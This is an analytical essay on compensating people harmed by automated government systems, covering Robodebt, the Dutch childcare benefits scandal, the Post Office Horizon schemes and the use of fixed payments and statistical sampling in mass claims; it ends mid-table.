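Suppose a system wronged 10,000 people, of whom 9,000 lost A$500 each and 1,000 lost A$15,500 each, for a total of A$20 million. Paying everyone A$2,000 would cost the same amount, but most people would get four times their loss and the worst affected would get 13 per cent of theirs. Assessing every case would match payments to losses, but at A$800 a case it would add A$8 million. If the scheme instead offers A$500 to anyone who wants it and assesses only the other 1,000, the assessments cost A$800,000. Large schemes often let people choose for this reason, but this relies on people with large losses knowing that they have them and being able to cope with the paperwork.

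Payments don't have to depend on proven losses. The Dutch government promised at least €30,000 to each recognised victim of its childcare benefits scandal, and Slovenia paid its "erased" residents for each month they were off the register of permanent residents.

### The first Robodebt settlement

The A$112 million settlement of 2021 used a formula. By then the government had refunded A$707.9 million of the money it had taken and promised to refund the rest, so the main thing left to pay for was the time people had spent without it. After legal costs, the agency divided the settlement by simple interest:

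amount taken × years the government held it × interest rate

At a hypothetical rate of 5 per cent, someone who was without A$2,000 for three years would be due A$300, as would someone without A$4,000 for 18 months. The agency's records contained both the amounts and the dates, so nobody had to prove anything. After A$8.4 million in legal costs, the settlement averaged roughly A$260 for each of the 394,000 people due a share.

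The formula did not account for distress, and it gave nothing to people who had received an unlawful debt but never paid it. In the Federal Court of Australia's 2021 judgment, Justice Murphy explained why he still thought the settlement very favourable. He doubted that the government owed benefit recipients a duty of care, which they needed for a negligence claim. The applicants had also alleged that officials knew the scheme was unlawful, but he saw little evidence of that and wrote that a blunder is usually a better explanation than a conspiracy.

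### New evidence reopens the case

The Royal Commission of 2022–23 published thousands of documents, many of which the applicants' lawyers had never seen. The documents showed that in late 2014 the Department of Social Services' own lawyers had warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. In February 2015 ministers were told in a briefing that the department thought new legislation would be needed. By 3 March the proposal going to cabinet stated that no legislation was required, and it didn't mention averaging.

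This evidence supported a claim for misfeasance in public office, which the applicants hadn't made in 2021. To win, they would have had to show that officials acted beyond their powers and knew this or were recklessly indifferent to it. They would also have had to show that the officials knew people would probably be harmed, or were recklessly indifferent to that risk, and that harm followed. The internal documents mattered so much because few claimants can prove what an official was thinking.

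In September 2024 two group members, Nathan Knox and David Mandell, asked for permission to appeal against the first settlement, more than three years after the court approved it. The government reached agreement with them at mediation in July 2025, a month before the hearing. Attorney-General Rowland announced the agreement in *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement* and said it would be the largest class action settlement in Australian history. On 23 June 2026 Justice Beach set aside the 2021 orders and approved the new settlement, according to the Federal Court of Australia. People kept whatever they had received from the first settlement.

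The government did not admit liability, and no court has decided whether any official committed misfeasance. But Beach thought the case was stronger for the period from 2017, when the scheme's problems had become well known. The harm was the same in both settlements, and the compensation rose from A$112 million to A$475 million largely because a royal commission had found evidence that let the claimants prove more. Most people wronged by an automated system will never have such an inquiry to help them.

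SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) put the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. That appears to include A$1.76 billion in debts that the government had no right to claim and later cancelled or refunded.

### How the 2026 settlement divides the money

The government will pay up to A$548.5 million. Of this, A$475 million is for compensation, up to A$13.5 million for legal costs and up to A$60 million for running the scheme. The money for legal and running costs is separate from the compensation, so high administration costs don't reduce anyone's payment.

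| Category | Who is in it | Fixed payment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | People whose debt relied at least partly on averaging, and from whom the government collected nothing | A$1,000, with evidence of a loss |
| 2 | People whose debt relied wholly on averaging, and from whom the government collected some or all of it | A$1,750, without evidence |
| 3(a) | People whose debt the agency later recalculated to less than it had collected | A$1,750, without evidence |
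| 3(b) | People whose recalculated debt was at least as much as the agency had collected | A$1,000, with evidence of a loss |
| 4 | People whose debt relied on income details they supplied themselves | None, and no assessment |
| 5 | People close to someone whose death a Robodebt contributed to, and who became mentally ill as a result | None, but they can ask for an assessment |

Both sums are at the top of the ranges in the Federal Court of Australia's notice to group members, which had suggested A$750 to A$1,750 for the higher payment and A$350 to A$1,000 for the lower one.

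The categories depend on what the agency did rather than how badly people suffered, so the agency can sort nearly everyone from its own files at little cost. Beach's reason for the higher payment was that people who had paid an unlawful debt had very likely suffered some stress and inconvenience. That is a fair rule of thumb, but it produces some odd results. Someone who repaid A$50 of an averaged debt can collect A$1,750 without evidence, while someone who fought a A$10,000 debt for a year and never paid it needs evidence to get A$1,000.

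Anyone in categories 1 to 3 can ask for an individual assessment instead. They have to show that, more likely than not, the debt materially contributed to their loss, so it needn't have been the only cause. The administrator, Gordon Legal, can award:

- financial losses beyond the debt itself, such as lost wages;
- up to A$20,000 for distress and inconvenience that followed from a financial loss or physical harm;
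- up to A$50,000 for a personal injury, including a recognised psychiatric illness, with support from a medical practitioner;
- aggravated damages, without a cap, if the way the agency pursued the debt made the harm significantly worse;
- interest, and funeral costs where a debt contributed to someone's death.

The caps stop a few very large claims from using up a limited fund, but the most seriously injured people lose the most compensation as a result. If one person's illness would otherwise merit A$60,000 and another's A$200,000, both get A$50,000 for it, although they can also claim for lost wages.

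One objector told the court that many people couldn't afford medical help at the time, so they have no records to submit now. Beach expected the administrator to be sensible about missing documents. It would be better to list the other kinds of evidence that count. The agency's own notes of a distressed phone call, for example, are evidence from the time, and the claimant doesn't have to find them.

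For many people the fixed payment is the better choice even if they lost more than A$1,750. Someone with a 30 per cent chance of proving an A$5,000 loss would get A$1,500 on average from an assessment, and would have to wait longer for it. A scheme can reduce the risk of choosing an assessment by guaranteeing the fixed sum to anyone whose assessment comes out lower.

After checking the assessments for consistency, the administrator sends each person a preliminary result. Recipients have 60 days to ask for a reassessment, but the same administrator carries it out, which is a weak safeguard against its own mistakes.

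The value of a payment also depends on tax and benefit rules. The simplified benefit rule used earlier takes 50 cents for each dollar of fortnightly income above A$100, so counting A$1,750 as one fortnight's income could cost someone A$825 in benefits. The government promised to prevent this in the Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax*, which also covers the schemes that normally recover money from compensation awards. The bill for these exemptions passed the Senate on 17 September, according to the parliamentary tracker OPAX's page *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026). The income tax exemption was to follow in separate legislation by mid-2027.

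### A worked example

The fund and the deductions from it are real, but the other figures below are hypothetical. The A$475 million fund has to cover A$35 million for the company that financed the case, A$170,000 for the eight people who brought it, and up to A$130,000 for independent lawyers who advised the judge. That leaves about A$439.7 million, before any interest the fund earns.

Suppose 100,000 of the roughly 125,000 people who registered take the A$1,750 payment and the other 25,000 choose an assessment. The fixed payments cost A$175 million, leaving A$264.7 million, or about A$10,600 for each assessed claim. What those 25,000 people get depends on how their claims compare with that figure:

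| Average assessed claim | Total claimed | Share paid | Payment on a A$20,000 claim | Money returned to the government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A$8,000 | A$200 million | 100 per cent | A$20,000 | A$64.7 million |
| A$15,000 | A$375 million | 71 per cent | A$14,100 | None |
| A$25,000 | A$625 million | 42 per cent | A$8,500 | None |

The fixed payments come out first and are never reduced. If the assessed claims exceed the money left, the administrator reduces them all by the same proportion, so the people who say they suffered most carry all the risk of a shortfall. The government gets any surplus. The evidence before Beach suggested that assessed claims would be paid at close to their full value, but it was based on what people indicated when they registered, before anyone had submitted a claim.

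The possibility of a reduction also delays payment, because the administrator can't be sure what share it can afford to pay until it has nearly all the assessments. The court heard that the fixed payments should be finished by February 2027 and the assessed ones by the end of July 2028.

A random sample could shorten the wait. Suppose the administrator assesses 500 of the 25,000 claims first and finds an average of A$12,000, with a standard deviation of A$15,000. The standard error is A$15,000 ÷ √500, or about A$670, so the 95 per cent confidence interval for the average runs from about A$10,700 to A$13,300. The total would probably be between A$267 million and A$333 million. Even at the top of that range, the fund could pay 79 per cent of every claim. The administrator could therefore pay 70 per cent of each claim as soon as it had been assessed, and the rest of each person's share at the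 end.

### The funder's share

Omni Bridgeway, a litigation funder, paid part of the cost of reopening the case and took on the risk of paying the government's legal costs. It asked for 15 per cent of the compensation, or A$71.25 million. Its contracts with some group members allowed 20 per cent, but most members had not signed one. The independent lawyers suggested A$22.7 million, and the government suggested between A$5.9 million and A$35.3 million.

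Beach allowed the funder A$35 million, about 7.4 per cent of the settlement. He started from what the funder had put at risk, not the size of the settlement. The funder spent about A$6.7 million on legal fees and insurance, so it still gets more than five times that amount. It had committed itself in stages, the case had settled early, and it incurred many of the costs after the mediation, when most of the risk had passed.

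Omni Bridgeway argued that a percentage gives a funder the same interest as group members in a large settlement, while a multiple of costs gives it a reason to settle later and spend more. That is a good argument in general, and Beach only partly answered it by saying that courts can disallow inflated costs. Beach also accepted that probably nobody else would have funded the case. Even so, A$71.25 million would have been a very large return on less than a year's risk.

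Group members may not gain from the cut. If the assessed claims fit within the fund, the extra A$36.25 million goes back to the government, which had argued for the lower commission. If they exceed it, the extra money adds about A$1,450 to the average payment in the example above. Caulfield (2026) reported in *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* that the funder has since challenged the decision.

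### Fixed sums for millions of people

The UN Compensation Commission shows that fixed payments can be used on a large scale. The Security Council set it up in 1991 to compensate people, companies and governments for losses from Iraq's invasion of Kuwait. It received about 2.7 million claims and awarded about $52.4 billion, which Iraq finished paying from its oil revenue in 2022.

The largest groups of claims came from individuals, and the Commission dealt with these first. A person forced to leave Iraq or Kuwait could get $2,500, and a family could get $5,000. These amounts rose to $4,000 and $8,000 for those who agreed not to claim for anything else. People with small losses therefore had a reason to accept a quick payment, which left the Commission more time for serious claims. Anyone with larger losses could take the lower sum and claim separately, in one category for losses up to $100,000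 and another for losses above that.

Hundreds of thousands of people had left in a hurry, often without papers. The Commission's staff collected travel records from governments and matched them with the claims by computer. They examined a sample of the unmatched claims by hand and used the results to decide what to do with the rest.

A deployer's log of decisions could serve the same purpose as those travel records. But the Commission had two other advantages that few claimants will share. The Security Council had already declared Iraq liable, so nobody had to prove fault, and Iraq had only a limited say in the review of individual claims. A company that a court hasn't yet found liable will insist on contesting each claim.

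### Estimating damages from a sample

In *Hilao v. Estate of Marcos*, the court went further and used a sample to set the damages themselves. About 10,000 Filipinos or their families sued in the United States over torture, killings and disappearances under the dictator Ferdinand Marcos. After removing claims that were invalid on their face, the court had a computer pick 137 of the remaining 9,541 at random. A court-appointed official supervised the collection of evidence from these claimants and recommended rejecting six of the 137 claims, about 4 per cent.

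He suggested treating 5 per cent of the other claims as invalid too. He then multiplied the remaining number in each group by the sample's average award for that group, which was about $52,000 for torture, $108,000 for a disappearance and $129,000 for a killing. A jury largely followed his recommendations, and compensatory damages came to more than $760 million. The 135 people in the sample whose claims succeeded received individual amounts. The other claimants in each group received equal shares, regardless of how long any torture had lasted.

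An appeal court upheld this in 1996, reasoning that the estate had a stake only in the total, which the sample estimated well enough, and that thousands of separate trials would have been impractical. A dissenting judge thought that each person still had to prove their own injury and loss. American law has since moved closer to the dissent, though the judge offered no practical way to try 10,000 cases.

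Collecting the money was harder than calculating it. The first general payment to class members, in 2011, was $1,000 each. The Philippines later set aside 10 billion pesos under a separate law and divided it by points: ten for a killing or disappearance, six to nine for torture and three to five for detention. With 11,103 recognised victims, one point was worth about 177,000 pesos. Points suit a limited fund because they avoid promising amounts that later have to be cut, but people don't know what a point is worth until officials have scored every claim.

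In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes*, the sex discrimination case, all nine justices of the US Supreme Court rejected Hilao's method as "Trial by Formula". The lower court had suggested trying a sample of the women's claims and applying the result to the rest.

Courts can still accept samples, as *Tyson Foods v. Bouaphakeo* (2016) showed. Workers at an Iowa pork plant wanted pay for time spent putting on and taking off protective gear. Their expert analysed 744 filmed observations and estimated that this took an average of 18 minutes a day in two departments and about 21 in a third. The jury awarded $2.9 million to more than 3,000 workers, and the Supreme Court upheld the verdict by six votes to two. Each worker could have relied on the same average in an individual lawsuit because Tyson had failed to record the time. The Wal-Mart women couldn't have relied on a shared average because they worked in different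 stores for different managers.

This gives claimants a fairly practical test, which is whether the sample would help one person who sued alone. If an agency made everyone it wrongly accused phone the same help line and kept no record of how long they waited, an average wait from a sample of calls might well be acceptable. The 15 per cent error rate in the earlier audit example would fail the test.

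People also need to have suffered a concrete harm. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau's rule-based software had flagged people as possible terrorists or drug traffickers because their first and last names matched names on a government list. The software didn't compare dates of birth. The class had 8,185 members, but the Supreme Court held that only the 1,853 whose reports had gone to other businesses could get damages for the false match. The other 6,332 had the same false alert in their files, but the Court didn't consider that alone a concrete harm.

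These limits apply most directly when a defendant fights a case to judgment. In a settlement, the two sides can agree to a formula that a court might not have imposed. Robodebt's interest formula and fixed payments both came about through settlement.

### Australia's payments for income apportionment

Unlike a private defendant, a government can ask parliament to change the law. Australia did so for income apportionment, another unlawful way of calculating benefit debts. *Resolution Approach for Income Apportionment* (Office of Impact Analysis, 2025) estimated that the method could have affected 5.5 million debts, worth A$4.4 billion and held by about 3 million people, far more than Robodebt affected. Income apportionment was a method for reviewing people's cases rather than an automated scheme, but its errors had a shared cause, as Robodebt's did.

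The agency used apportionment when a person's pay period didn't line up with their benefit fortnights. Suppose a woman's fortnightly pay period covers the last week of one benefit fortnight and the first week of the next. She works only in the second week of the pay period and earns A$700. Under the old law, all A$700 belonged to the second benefit fortnight, but apportionment put A$350 in each.

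The error could favour either the recipient or the government. Under the simplified benefit rule, the correct calculation reduces her benefits by A$300 and apportionment reduces them by only A$250, so she gains A$50. In a worked example from the Parliamentary Library's *Bills Digest No. 16, 2025-26*, a briefing for members of parliament, apportionment creates a false overpayment of A$62.70 over four weeks.

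The Parliament of Australia's *Social Security and Other Legislation Amendment (Technical Changes No. 2) Act 2025* (2025) treats past decisions as always having been valid if apportionment was the only thing wrong with them. It does not validate Robodebt's averaging. It also preserves claims people already had under judge-made law, so it did not bar all court action.

In return, people can apply for a payment for each affected debt from September 2003 to December 2020. TasCOSS's *Australian Government*, a guide from a Tasmanian welfare organisation, lists the amounts:

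| Size of the debt | Payment |
|---|---|
| Less than A$200 | The full amount of the debt |
| A$200 to A$1,999 | A$200 |
| A$2,000 to A$4,999 | A$400 |
| A$5,000 or more | A$600 |

Applications close on 29 January 2027, or a year later for people who could not apply because of special circumstances, according to Guides to Social Policy Law's *Income Apportionment Resolution Scheme*. Anyone who accepts a payment gives up the right to sue over apportionment, including the claims the Act preserved. They still owe the debt, and CSMC (2026) warns in a fact sheet that the agency may ask people to resume repaying it.

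The government's main argument was that reviewing each debt would be impractical. According to the impact analysis published by the Office of Impact Analysis (2025), officials would have to check each one by hand to find out whether apportionment had affected it. The debts were 19 years old on average, and many of the payslips would be gone. People had fully repaid 97 per cent of the debts. If each review took three hours, reviewing all 5.5 million debts would take about 10,000 people one year.

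The small payments are also easier to defend than they look. Services Australia recalculated 410 affected debts from a sample and found that 264 should have been lower, by a median of A$99, and 119 should have been higher. Many people who apply will therefore get more than apportionment cost them.

But the agency hadn't designed the sample for setting compensation, and the sample left out family and childcare payments. Only about 5 per cent of the recalculations used the exact days people had earned their money. In a separate sample of debts that had gone to a tribunal, the average reduction was A$608, slightly more than the maximum payment.

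The tariff also depends on the size and number of the debts, not the size of the error. The Parliamentary Library pointed out that someone with five debts of A$300 could get A$1,000, while someone with a single debt of A$15,000 would get A$600. The government gave no clear reason for starting coverage in 2003, although it accepted that the practice had been unlawful since at least 1991.

ACOSS (2025), the national body for community welfare groups, welcomed the payments when the government announced them. It later told a parliamentary inquiry that they fell short of what many people had lost. The charity Anglicare Australia opposed the validation and worried that people on low incomes would feel they had to accept whatever they were offered. Coalition senators objected in their *Additional Comments* that the bill left the scheme's operating details to the minister.

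The government had a good case for a tariff but a much weaker one for validating the debts. It could have made the same payments, cancelled the 3 per cent of debts that people hadn't fully repaid (as ACOSS wanted), and let anyone with good records ask for a recalculation under the old law. That would have avoided millions of manual reviews without asking people to keep repaying debts that the government had calculated unlawfully. People have to apply for the money, and the government expected only about 900,000 to do so.

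A payment of this size does little for someone with a wrongful conviction. The government had contacted 159 people whose criminal prosecutions were affected by apportionment, and at least two people were in prison when prosecutors reported on the problem in 2023. The Commonwealth Ombudsman was concerned that the bill did not address such cases.

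## Running a compensation scheme

Even a simple tariff needs an office that can receive claims, decide them and handle disputes. The Dutch scheme for parents wronged over childcare benefits has paid a basic sum to nearly everyone it recognised as a victim, but it has fallen years behind on claims that need individual judgment.

### What the tax office did to parents

Dutch parents get childcare benefit in advance, and officials check later whether they were entitled to it. For years, the tax office reclaimed a whole year's benefit over small mistakes. A parent who had received €12,000 and couldn't show she had paid her €300 share of the bill might have to repay all €12,000. The country's highest administrative court, part of the Council of State, accepted this reading of the law until 2019. Officials also stopped benefits for whole groups of parents whose childcare agency was under suspicion,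 and refused payment plans to people they labelled as deliberate or grossly negligent offenders.

The machine-learning model that helped choose which applicants to check came into use in 2013, and its inputs included whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Even with a better model, a parent could have lost a year's benefit over a missing receipt, because the law and officials' decisions determined how much a parent lost for a mistake.

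The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights had ruled on 31 individual complaints by the end of 2025. It found indirect racial discrimination in 27 and direct discrimination in one, according to the Dutch finance ministry's progress report, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026).

### The first test and the full assessment

The government promised the €30,000 minimum in December 2020, and parents had until the end of 2023 to apply. A new recovery office inside the benefits agency judged most claims twice. Staff first checked the records quickly to decide whether a parent should get €30,000 straight away. In the full assessment, a personal case handler wrote down the parent's story, went through the records year by year and, if the parent was a victim, apologised on the government's behalf. An independent committee reviewed the planned rejections.

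By the end of 2025, 69,577 people had applied. The office had finished assessing nearly all of them and had recognised 43,753 as victims. The average award was about €40,400. According to the Ministerie van Financiën report, a parent gets two standard payments for damage, one of 25 per cent of the amount she lost and one of €500 for every half-year between the first bad news about her benefit and the office's decision.

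Suppose a parent wrongly had to repay €8,000, and 12 years passed before the decision. She gets back the €8,000, plus €2,000 for financial damage and €12,000 for distress. That makes €22,000 before interest, so the office raises it to the €30,000 minimum. Each extra year of waiting adds €1,000 to the distress payment, which should encourage the government to hurry, but this parent would still get €30,000 after another five years. About 60 per cent of recognised parents received the minimum.

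The first test rejected about 14,740 parents who later succeeded in the full assessment, a third of everyone the office recognised. Another 5,286 gave up after failing the first test. Of those who carried on, roughly 43 per cent succeeded. The people who gave up may have had weaker cases, but even at half that success rate, more than 1,100 of them would have qualified. More of them might have continued if the office had written to tell them how often the full assessment reversed a rejection.

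Parents liked the personal contact. They gave their case handlers an average of 8.2 out of 10 in a survey in the third quarter of 2025. Parents were much less happy with the objection process, and 41 per cent gave it a failing mark in the following quarter.

### Objections and late decisions

A parent who disagrees with a decision can object to the recovery office, which usually takes advice from a committee before deciding again. The office has become much faster at this without reducing the queue:

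| End of year | Objections received so far | Completed so far | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 9,033 | 1,931 | 7,102 |
| 2024 | 14,190 | 5,603 | 8,587 |
| 2025 | 19,903 | 11,200 | 8,703 |

The office completed about 50% more objections in 2025 than in 2024, but new ones still arrived slightly faster than it could complete them. Dutch law allows 12 weeks to decide an objection when a committee advises on it, plus one six-week extension. In its answers to MPs, published in Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), the ministry acknowledges that the office usually misses these deadlines. In late 2025 the committee stage alone took an average of 21 weeks.

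Few objections change whether someone counts as a victim. By March 2026, only 92 parents had gained recognition this way after failing the full assessment. More often, a successful objection corrects the calculation or adds a year the office hadn't assessed. Almost half of the completed objections ended without a formal decision, often because the parent and the office settled.

If the office misses a deadline, a parent can send it a formal notice, and the office owes a penalty if it still doesn't decide. The parent can also ask a judge to set a new deadline, with a further penalty if the office misses it. By the end of 2025 the office had dealt with 50,524 such notices and paid more than €59 million in penalties. Judges had set 17,937 new deadlines, and the office had missed 14,083 of them (79 per cent).

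In June 2026 the Council of State concluded that the penalties no longer worked as an incentive. A lower court disagreed and imposed them again in July, according to a newsletter from Stichting Gelijkwaardig Herstel (SGH), a foundation that handles some claims for the state. The Council of State seems right, because taxpayers cover the penalties and staff have to process every notice. But without the penalties, a parent who has waited years gets nothing for the delay, and the office has even less reason to deal with her case. Judges could instead order the office to make an interim payment towards her claim.

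### Claims for further damage

The standard payments don't fully compensate families who lost a home, a job or a business. Parents can claim extra compensation after their full assessment, but only 3,348 had received it by the end of 2025. By then the office had also paid 115,368 of the victims' children a fixed amount based on their age. Officials could pay the children largely from a list, but for each claim for further damage, someone had to work out what had happened to the family.

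Parents had several ways to claim, each with its own procedure. A committee on actual damage worked from individual evidence. SGH, a foundation started by Princess Laurentien, calculates parents' damage from the stories they tell it. Other parents negotiated with the ministry or went to mediation. The government added and changed these routes to help parents, but Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), a March letter to parliament, says some parents held back because they thought a better one might come along.

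In January 2025 a committee under Chris van Dam, a former MP who had led a parliamentary inquiry into the scandal, advised the government to simplify the scheme, warning that settling the claims would otherwise take many more years. It recommended two routes with one generous tariff, and wanted the recovery office to deal first with objections about whether someone was a victim. The ministry followed its advice to stop checking every SGH calculation individually and to check quality separately. The committee also pointed to 2,000 to 3,000 families who had lost control of their affairs and would need more than another payment. Ministerie van Financiën's *Beantwoording van feitelijke vragen, ingediend bij Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* explains that support groups and municipalities can put families forward for intensive help, without strict entry criteria.

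Since December 2025, parents have chosen between SGH and MijnHerstel, a government website where they enter their own losses. Both use the same tariff. A parent has to make it plausible that she lost her home, for example, but usually doesn't have to prove that the benefits affair caused it. The exception is for parents who repaid less than €2,000 a year over one or two years, or whose benefit officials quickly restored. The scheme still presumes the connection for them if any of the following is true:

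- their benefit stopped while they were still using childcare;
- the government took at least 12 months to restore it;
- they were living at or below subsistence level.

Parents with unusually large losses can ask for an individual calculation, but they have to show both the cause and the amount. They can't go back to the tariff offer if the calculation comes out lower. The ministry reasons that the calculation is closer to the real loss. That is logical, but the rule will discourage cautious people with good claims. Guaranteeing 80 per cent of the offer, instead of all or none of it, would reduce their risk and still discourage weak claims.

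MijnHerstel began slowly. In its first half-year, about 2,300 parents signed up and about 75 signed a settlement, according to the Ministerie van Financiën's July letter, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026). More than 20,000 people had claimed further damage by June, and the ministry expected the total to reach the Van Dam committee's estimate of 26,000.

The government wanted to make every eligible parent an offer by the end of 2027. In September 2026 SGH was completing about 300 claims a month but needed to complete at least 675, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026). Over the 15 months from October, SGH would complete 4,500 claims at the first rate and about 10,100 at the second. Moinat's parliamentary question *De opnieuw opgelopen vertraging bij de hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026) cited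 a newspaper report that parents were waiting 180 days before SGH took up their claim.

Sandra Palmen, the junior minister responsible, set up a taskforce. In October, Ministerie van Financiën's *Versnellingsmaatregelen afhandeling bezwaar en aanvullende schade* (2026) attributed the pressure on the target partly to further-damage claims and partly to the old objections. MPs suggested taking simple cases first, and Palmen replied that this was already happening. Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026) reported that the government was by then likely to miss the target and that a year's delay would cost about €200 million.

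### What the €11.3 billion pays for

The planned budget for 2020 to 2028 is about €11.3 billion, but much of that is for things other than compensating parents, including payments to children and former partners, debt cancellation, help for families, penalties for late decisions and administration. Dividing the total by the 43,753 recognised parents gives about €258,000 each, more than six times the average award. That figure is useful for estimating what a similar scheme might cost a government, but it is a poor guide to what a victim receives.

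According to the Tweede Kamer answers, the government had spent around €6.9 billion by the end of 2025, including about €1.7 billion on the minimum payments and full assessments. It had also cancelled roughly €1.06 billion in debts to public bodies and paid off €216 million in arrears to private creditors. Payments to children averaged about €7,000 and totalled some €800 million.

About €4.3 billion remains for 2026 onwards. The ministry expects to spend 55 per cent of it on further damage, 20 per cent on other payments and support, and 25 per cent on administration. Administration would therefore cost nearly €1.1 billion, enough to pay the €30,000 minimum to about 36,000 people. The total budget could rise again, because the ministry had cut it from €11.6 billion after underspending in 2025 and expected to need at least some of that money later.

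### Believing parents or checking the records

In June 2026 the Dutch newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 of the parents who received compensation weren't victims. Its report relied on seven people closely involved and on internal emails and memos (summarised in NL Times, *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say*, 2026).

The dispute is about letters in which the tax office asked parents questions. It had often stopped a benefit because a parent hadn't answered. If a parent told the recovery office that no letter had come, and staff couldn't find a copy, they believed the parent and treated the stopped benefit as evidence of bias. Staff could find copies only of letters sent since 2017. But the benefits agency also had a register of letters sent and replies received, which it still used in its daily work. The government's auditors examined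 the register and found it reliable. NRC's sources said that senior officials and politicians had ignored warnings because they feared being accused of mistreating parents again.

The ministry called NRC's account wrong and incomplete. In its July letter, it argued that the register shows only that the agency sent a standard letter, not how the parent responded. Some parents delivered documents by hand, and the agency didn't always record them properly. A parent might also have qualified for another reason, which officials didn't need to look for once they had recognised her. Palmen refused to reassess anyone because this would upset families and delay the scheme further, and because the government had promised that families could keep the money unless they had knowingly claimed it without being entitled to it.

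The ministry has a good case for leaving past payments alone but a weaker one for not finding out how many were wrong. It could reassess a random sample of a few hundred files, invite those parents to take part, and promise in advance that nobody would lose money. If NRC is right, people who weren't victims received at least €600 million in minimum payments alone. Recognition also entitles parents to debt cancellation and their children to payments, so the full cost would be higher.

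The current position is also unfair. The office now uses the register when deciding objections and appeals, so a parent whose case is still open can face evidence that the office never used against her neighbour.

Checking records can also deny compensation to real victims. Suppose 10,000 people apply and 7,000 of them are victims. Paying everyone €30,000 sends €90 million to the 3,000 who are not. A records check that catches 80 per cent of those 3,000 saves €72 million, but if it also rejects 10 per cent of the real victims, 700 of them get nothing. Many people would accept the €72 million cost to avoid that, especially when the government's own records helped to cause the harm. Paying every applicant €5,000 first would send only €15 million to people who are not victims, and the office could then check records before paying more.

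The Dutch government chose its standard of proof before it knew which records it had. It would have done better to list every database first, test each on a few hundred files, and then decide how much weight to give it. Claimants could see anything that contradicted their account and reply to it.

### The Post Office schemes

Britain's Post Office scandal raised similar problems. The Post Office's Horizon accounting software, supplied by Fujitsu, did not use AI, but from 1999 it showed shortfalls at branches that had lost no money. The Post Office made the sub-postmasters who ran these branches pay the difference, and prosecutors relied on Horizon's figures to convict more than 900 people. In 2019 the Post Office settled with 555 claimants for £57.75 million, but legal and funding costs left them about £12 million, or roughly £20,000 each.

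The government then had to compensate these claimants again, alongside people who hadn't sued. This eventually led to four main schemes:

| Scheme | For whom | Who ran it | Fixed offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon Shortfall Scheme, 2020 | People without convictions who weren't part of the lawsuit | The Post Office | £75,000 |
| Group Litigation Order scheme, 2023 | People who had sued and had no conviction | The government | £75,000 |
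| Overturned Convictions scheme | People whose convictions the courts had quashed | The Post Office, then the government from 2025 | £600,000 |
| Horizon Convictions Redress Scheme, 2024 | People whose convictions Parliament had quashed | The government | £600,000 |

Every scheme eventually let people choose between the fixed offer and an assessment of their losses. But the Shortfall Scheme didn't introduce the £75,000 offer until 2024, almost four years after it opened, and until then even people with fairly small claims had to go through an assessment. By June 2025 the schemes had together paid more than £1 billion to more than 7,300 people.

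Parliament also had to choose between believing people and examining each case. In 2024 it quashed hundreds of convictions at once, accepting that a few of those convicted might have stolen money. To receive compensation, claimants had to sign a statement that they were innocent, and they risked prosecution if it was false. This requirement probably deters some false claims without making honest people find 20-year-old accounts.

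In July 2025 Wyn Williams, the retired judge who led the public inquiry, published a first volume on the scandal's effects on people and their compensation. He found that about 10,000 people were eligible under the schemes. He criticised the Post Office and the government for being unnecessarily adversarial about initial offers, which had lowered settlements. Shortfall Scheme claimants also had to prepare their claims without free legal advice. The government accepted Williams's recommendation that it pay for this advice.

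The National Audit Office reviewed several government compensation schemes in 2024 and found that departments had no central approach to setting them up, so each scheme tended to be slow and improvised. It wanted a common framework for future schemes. Williams went further and recommended a permanent public body to design and run them. The Dutch government is working on a more modest permanent advisory service under the interior ministry. Either would help to retain experienced staff between scandals, but a permanent body would still have to get the records from the agency at fault.

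### Choosing who decides and when

The agency that caused the harm usually has the best records but is the least trusted. Dutch parents can expect an offer from MijnHerstel, the ministry's website, after about a month, while SGH, which is outside the government, takes three times as long. Even so, four out of five choose SGH, according to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026). The ministry had hoped that more would choose MijnHerstel. Many parents are evidently willing to wait for someone outside the government to listen to them, so a scheme with an independent route needs to give it enough staff from the start.

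Full independence is hard to achieve when the state pays. SGH works under a contract with the ministry. Palmen appoints the members of the committee that advises on objections, and the recovery office makes the final decision. It would be better for the agency to supply the records and the money, and for an independent body to decide the claims. In the Robodebt settlement, the claimants' own law firm decides them.

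Claimants also need lawyers, and a scheme that offers free legal help must have enough of them. By January 2026, 20,632 Dutch parents had signed up for this help. The programme had 254 lawyers and had matched 19,446 parents with one, or about 77 parents per lawyer, though not all at the same time. Lawyers also need their clients' files, which the office took an average of 91 days to redact and release in 2025 and 45 days in early 2026.

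The office tried giving lawyers files with fewer redactions in return for confidentiality. This saved little time, because staff still had to weigh other people's privacy in each file. The lawyers also disliked receiving material they couldn't always show their clients, so the office dropped the idea.

Deadlines for claimants help an office plan its work, but they can be one-sided. Most Dutch parents had to apply for compensation for further damage by 31 March 2026, less than four months after MijnHerstel opened. Parents who miss the date may lose their claim, while the office pays a modest penalty for missing its own deadlines. Another 286 parents applied in the two months after the deadline, and officials must decide whether to accept each late claim. A scheme that is already late should accept late applications unless they cause real problems.

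Time limits can be useful when they apply to the people providing help. *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken* (Enneking, 2026) describes a bill that would set out the steps and deadlines for the support municipalities give families. Three municipalities with many affected families still had waiting lists in March.

By the end of 2025, judges had upheld only 69 of parents' 1,110 completed appeals against the recovery office's decisions. This may mean that most decisions were sound, but the office also settles about 45 per cent of appeals, presumably including many of the strongest. The success rate of appeals is hard to interpret unless a scheme also publishes how many cases it settled and how much the payments changed.

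Queues give an earlier warning. Dividing the number of open cases by the number completed each month shows roughly how long the last person in the queue will wait if nothing changes:

| Queue | Open cases | Completed per month | Time to clear |
|---|---|---|---|
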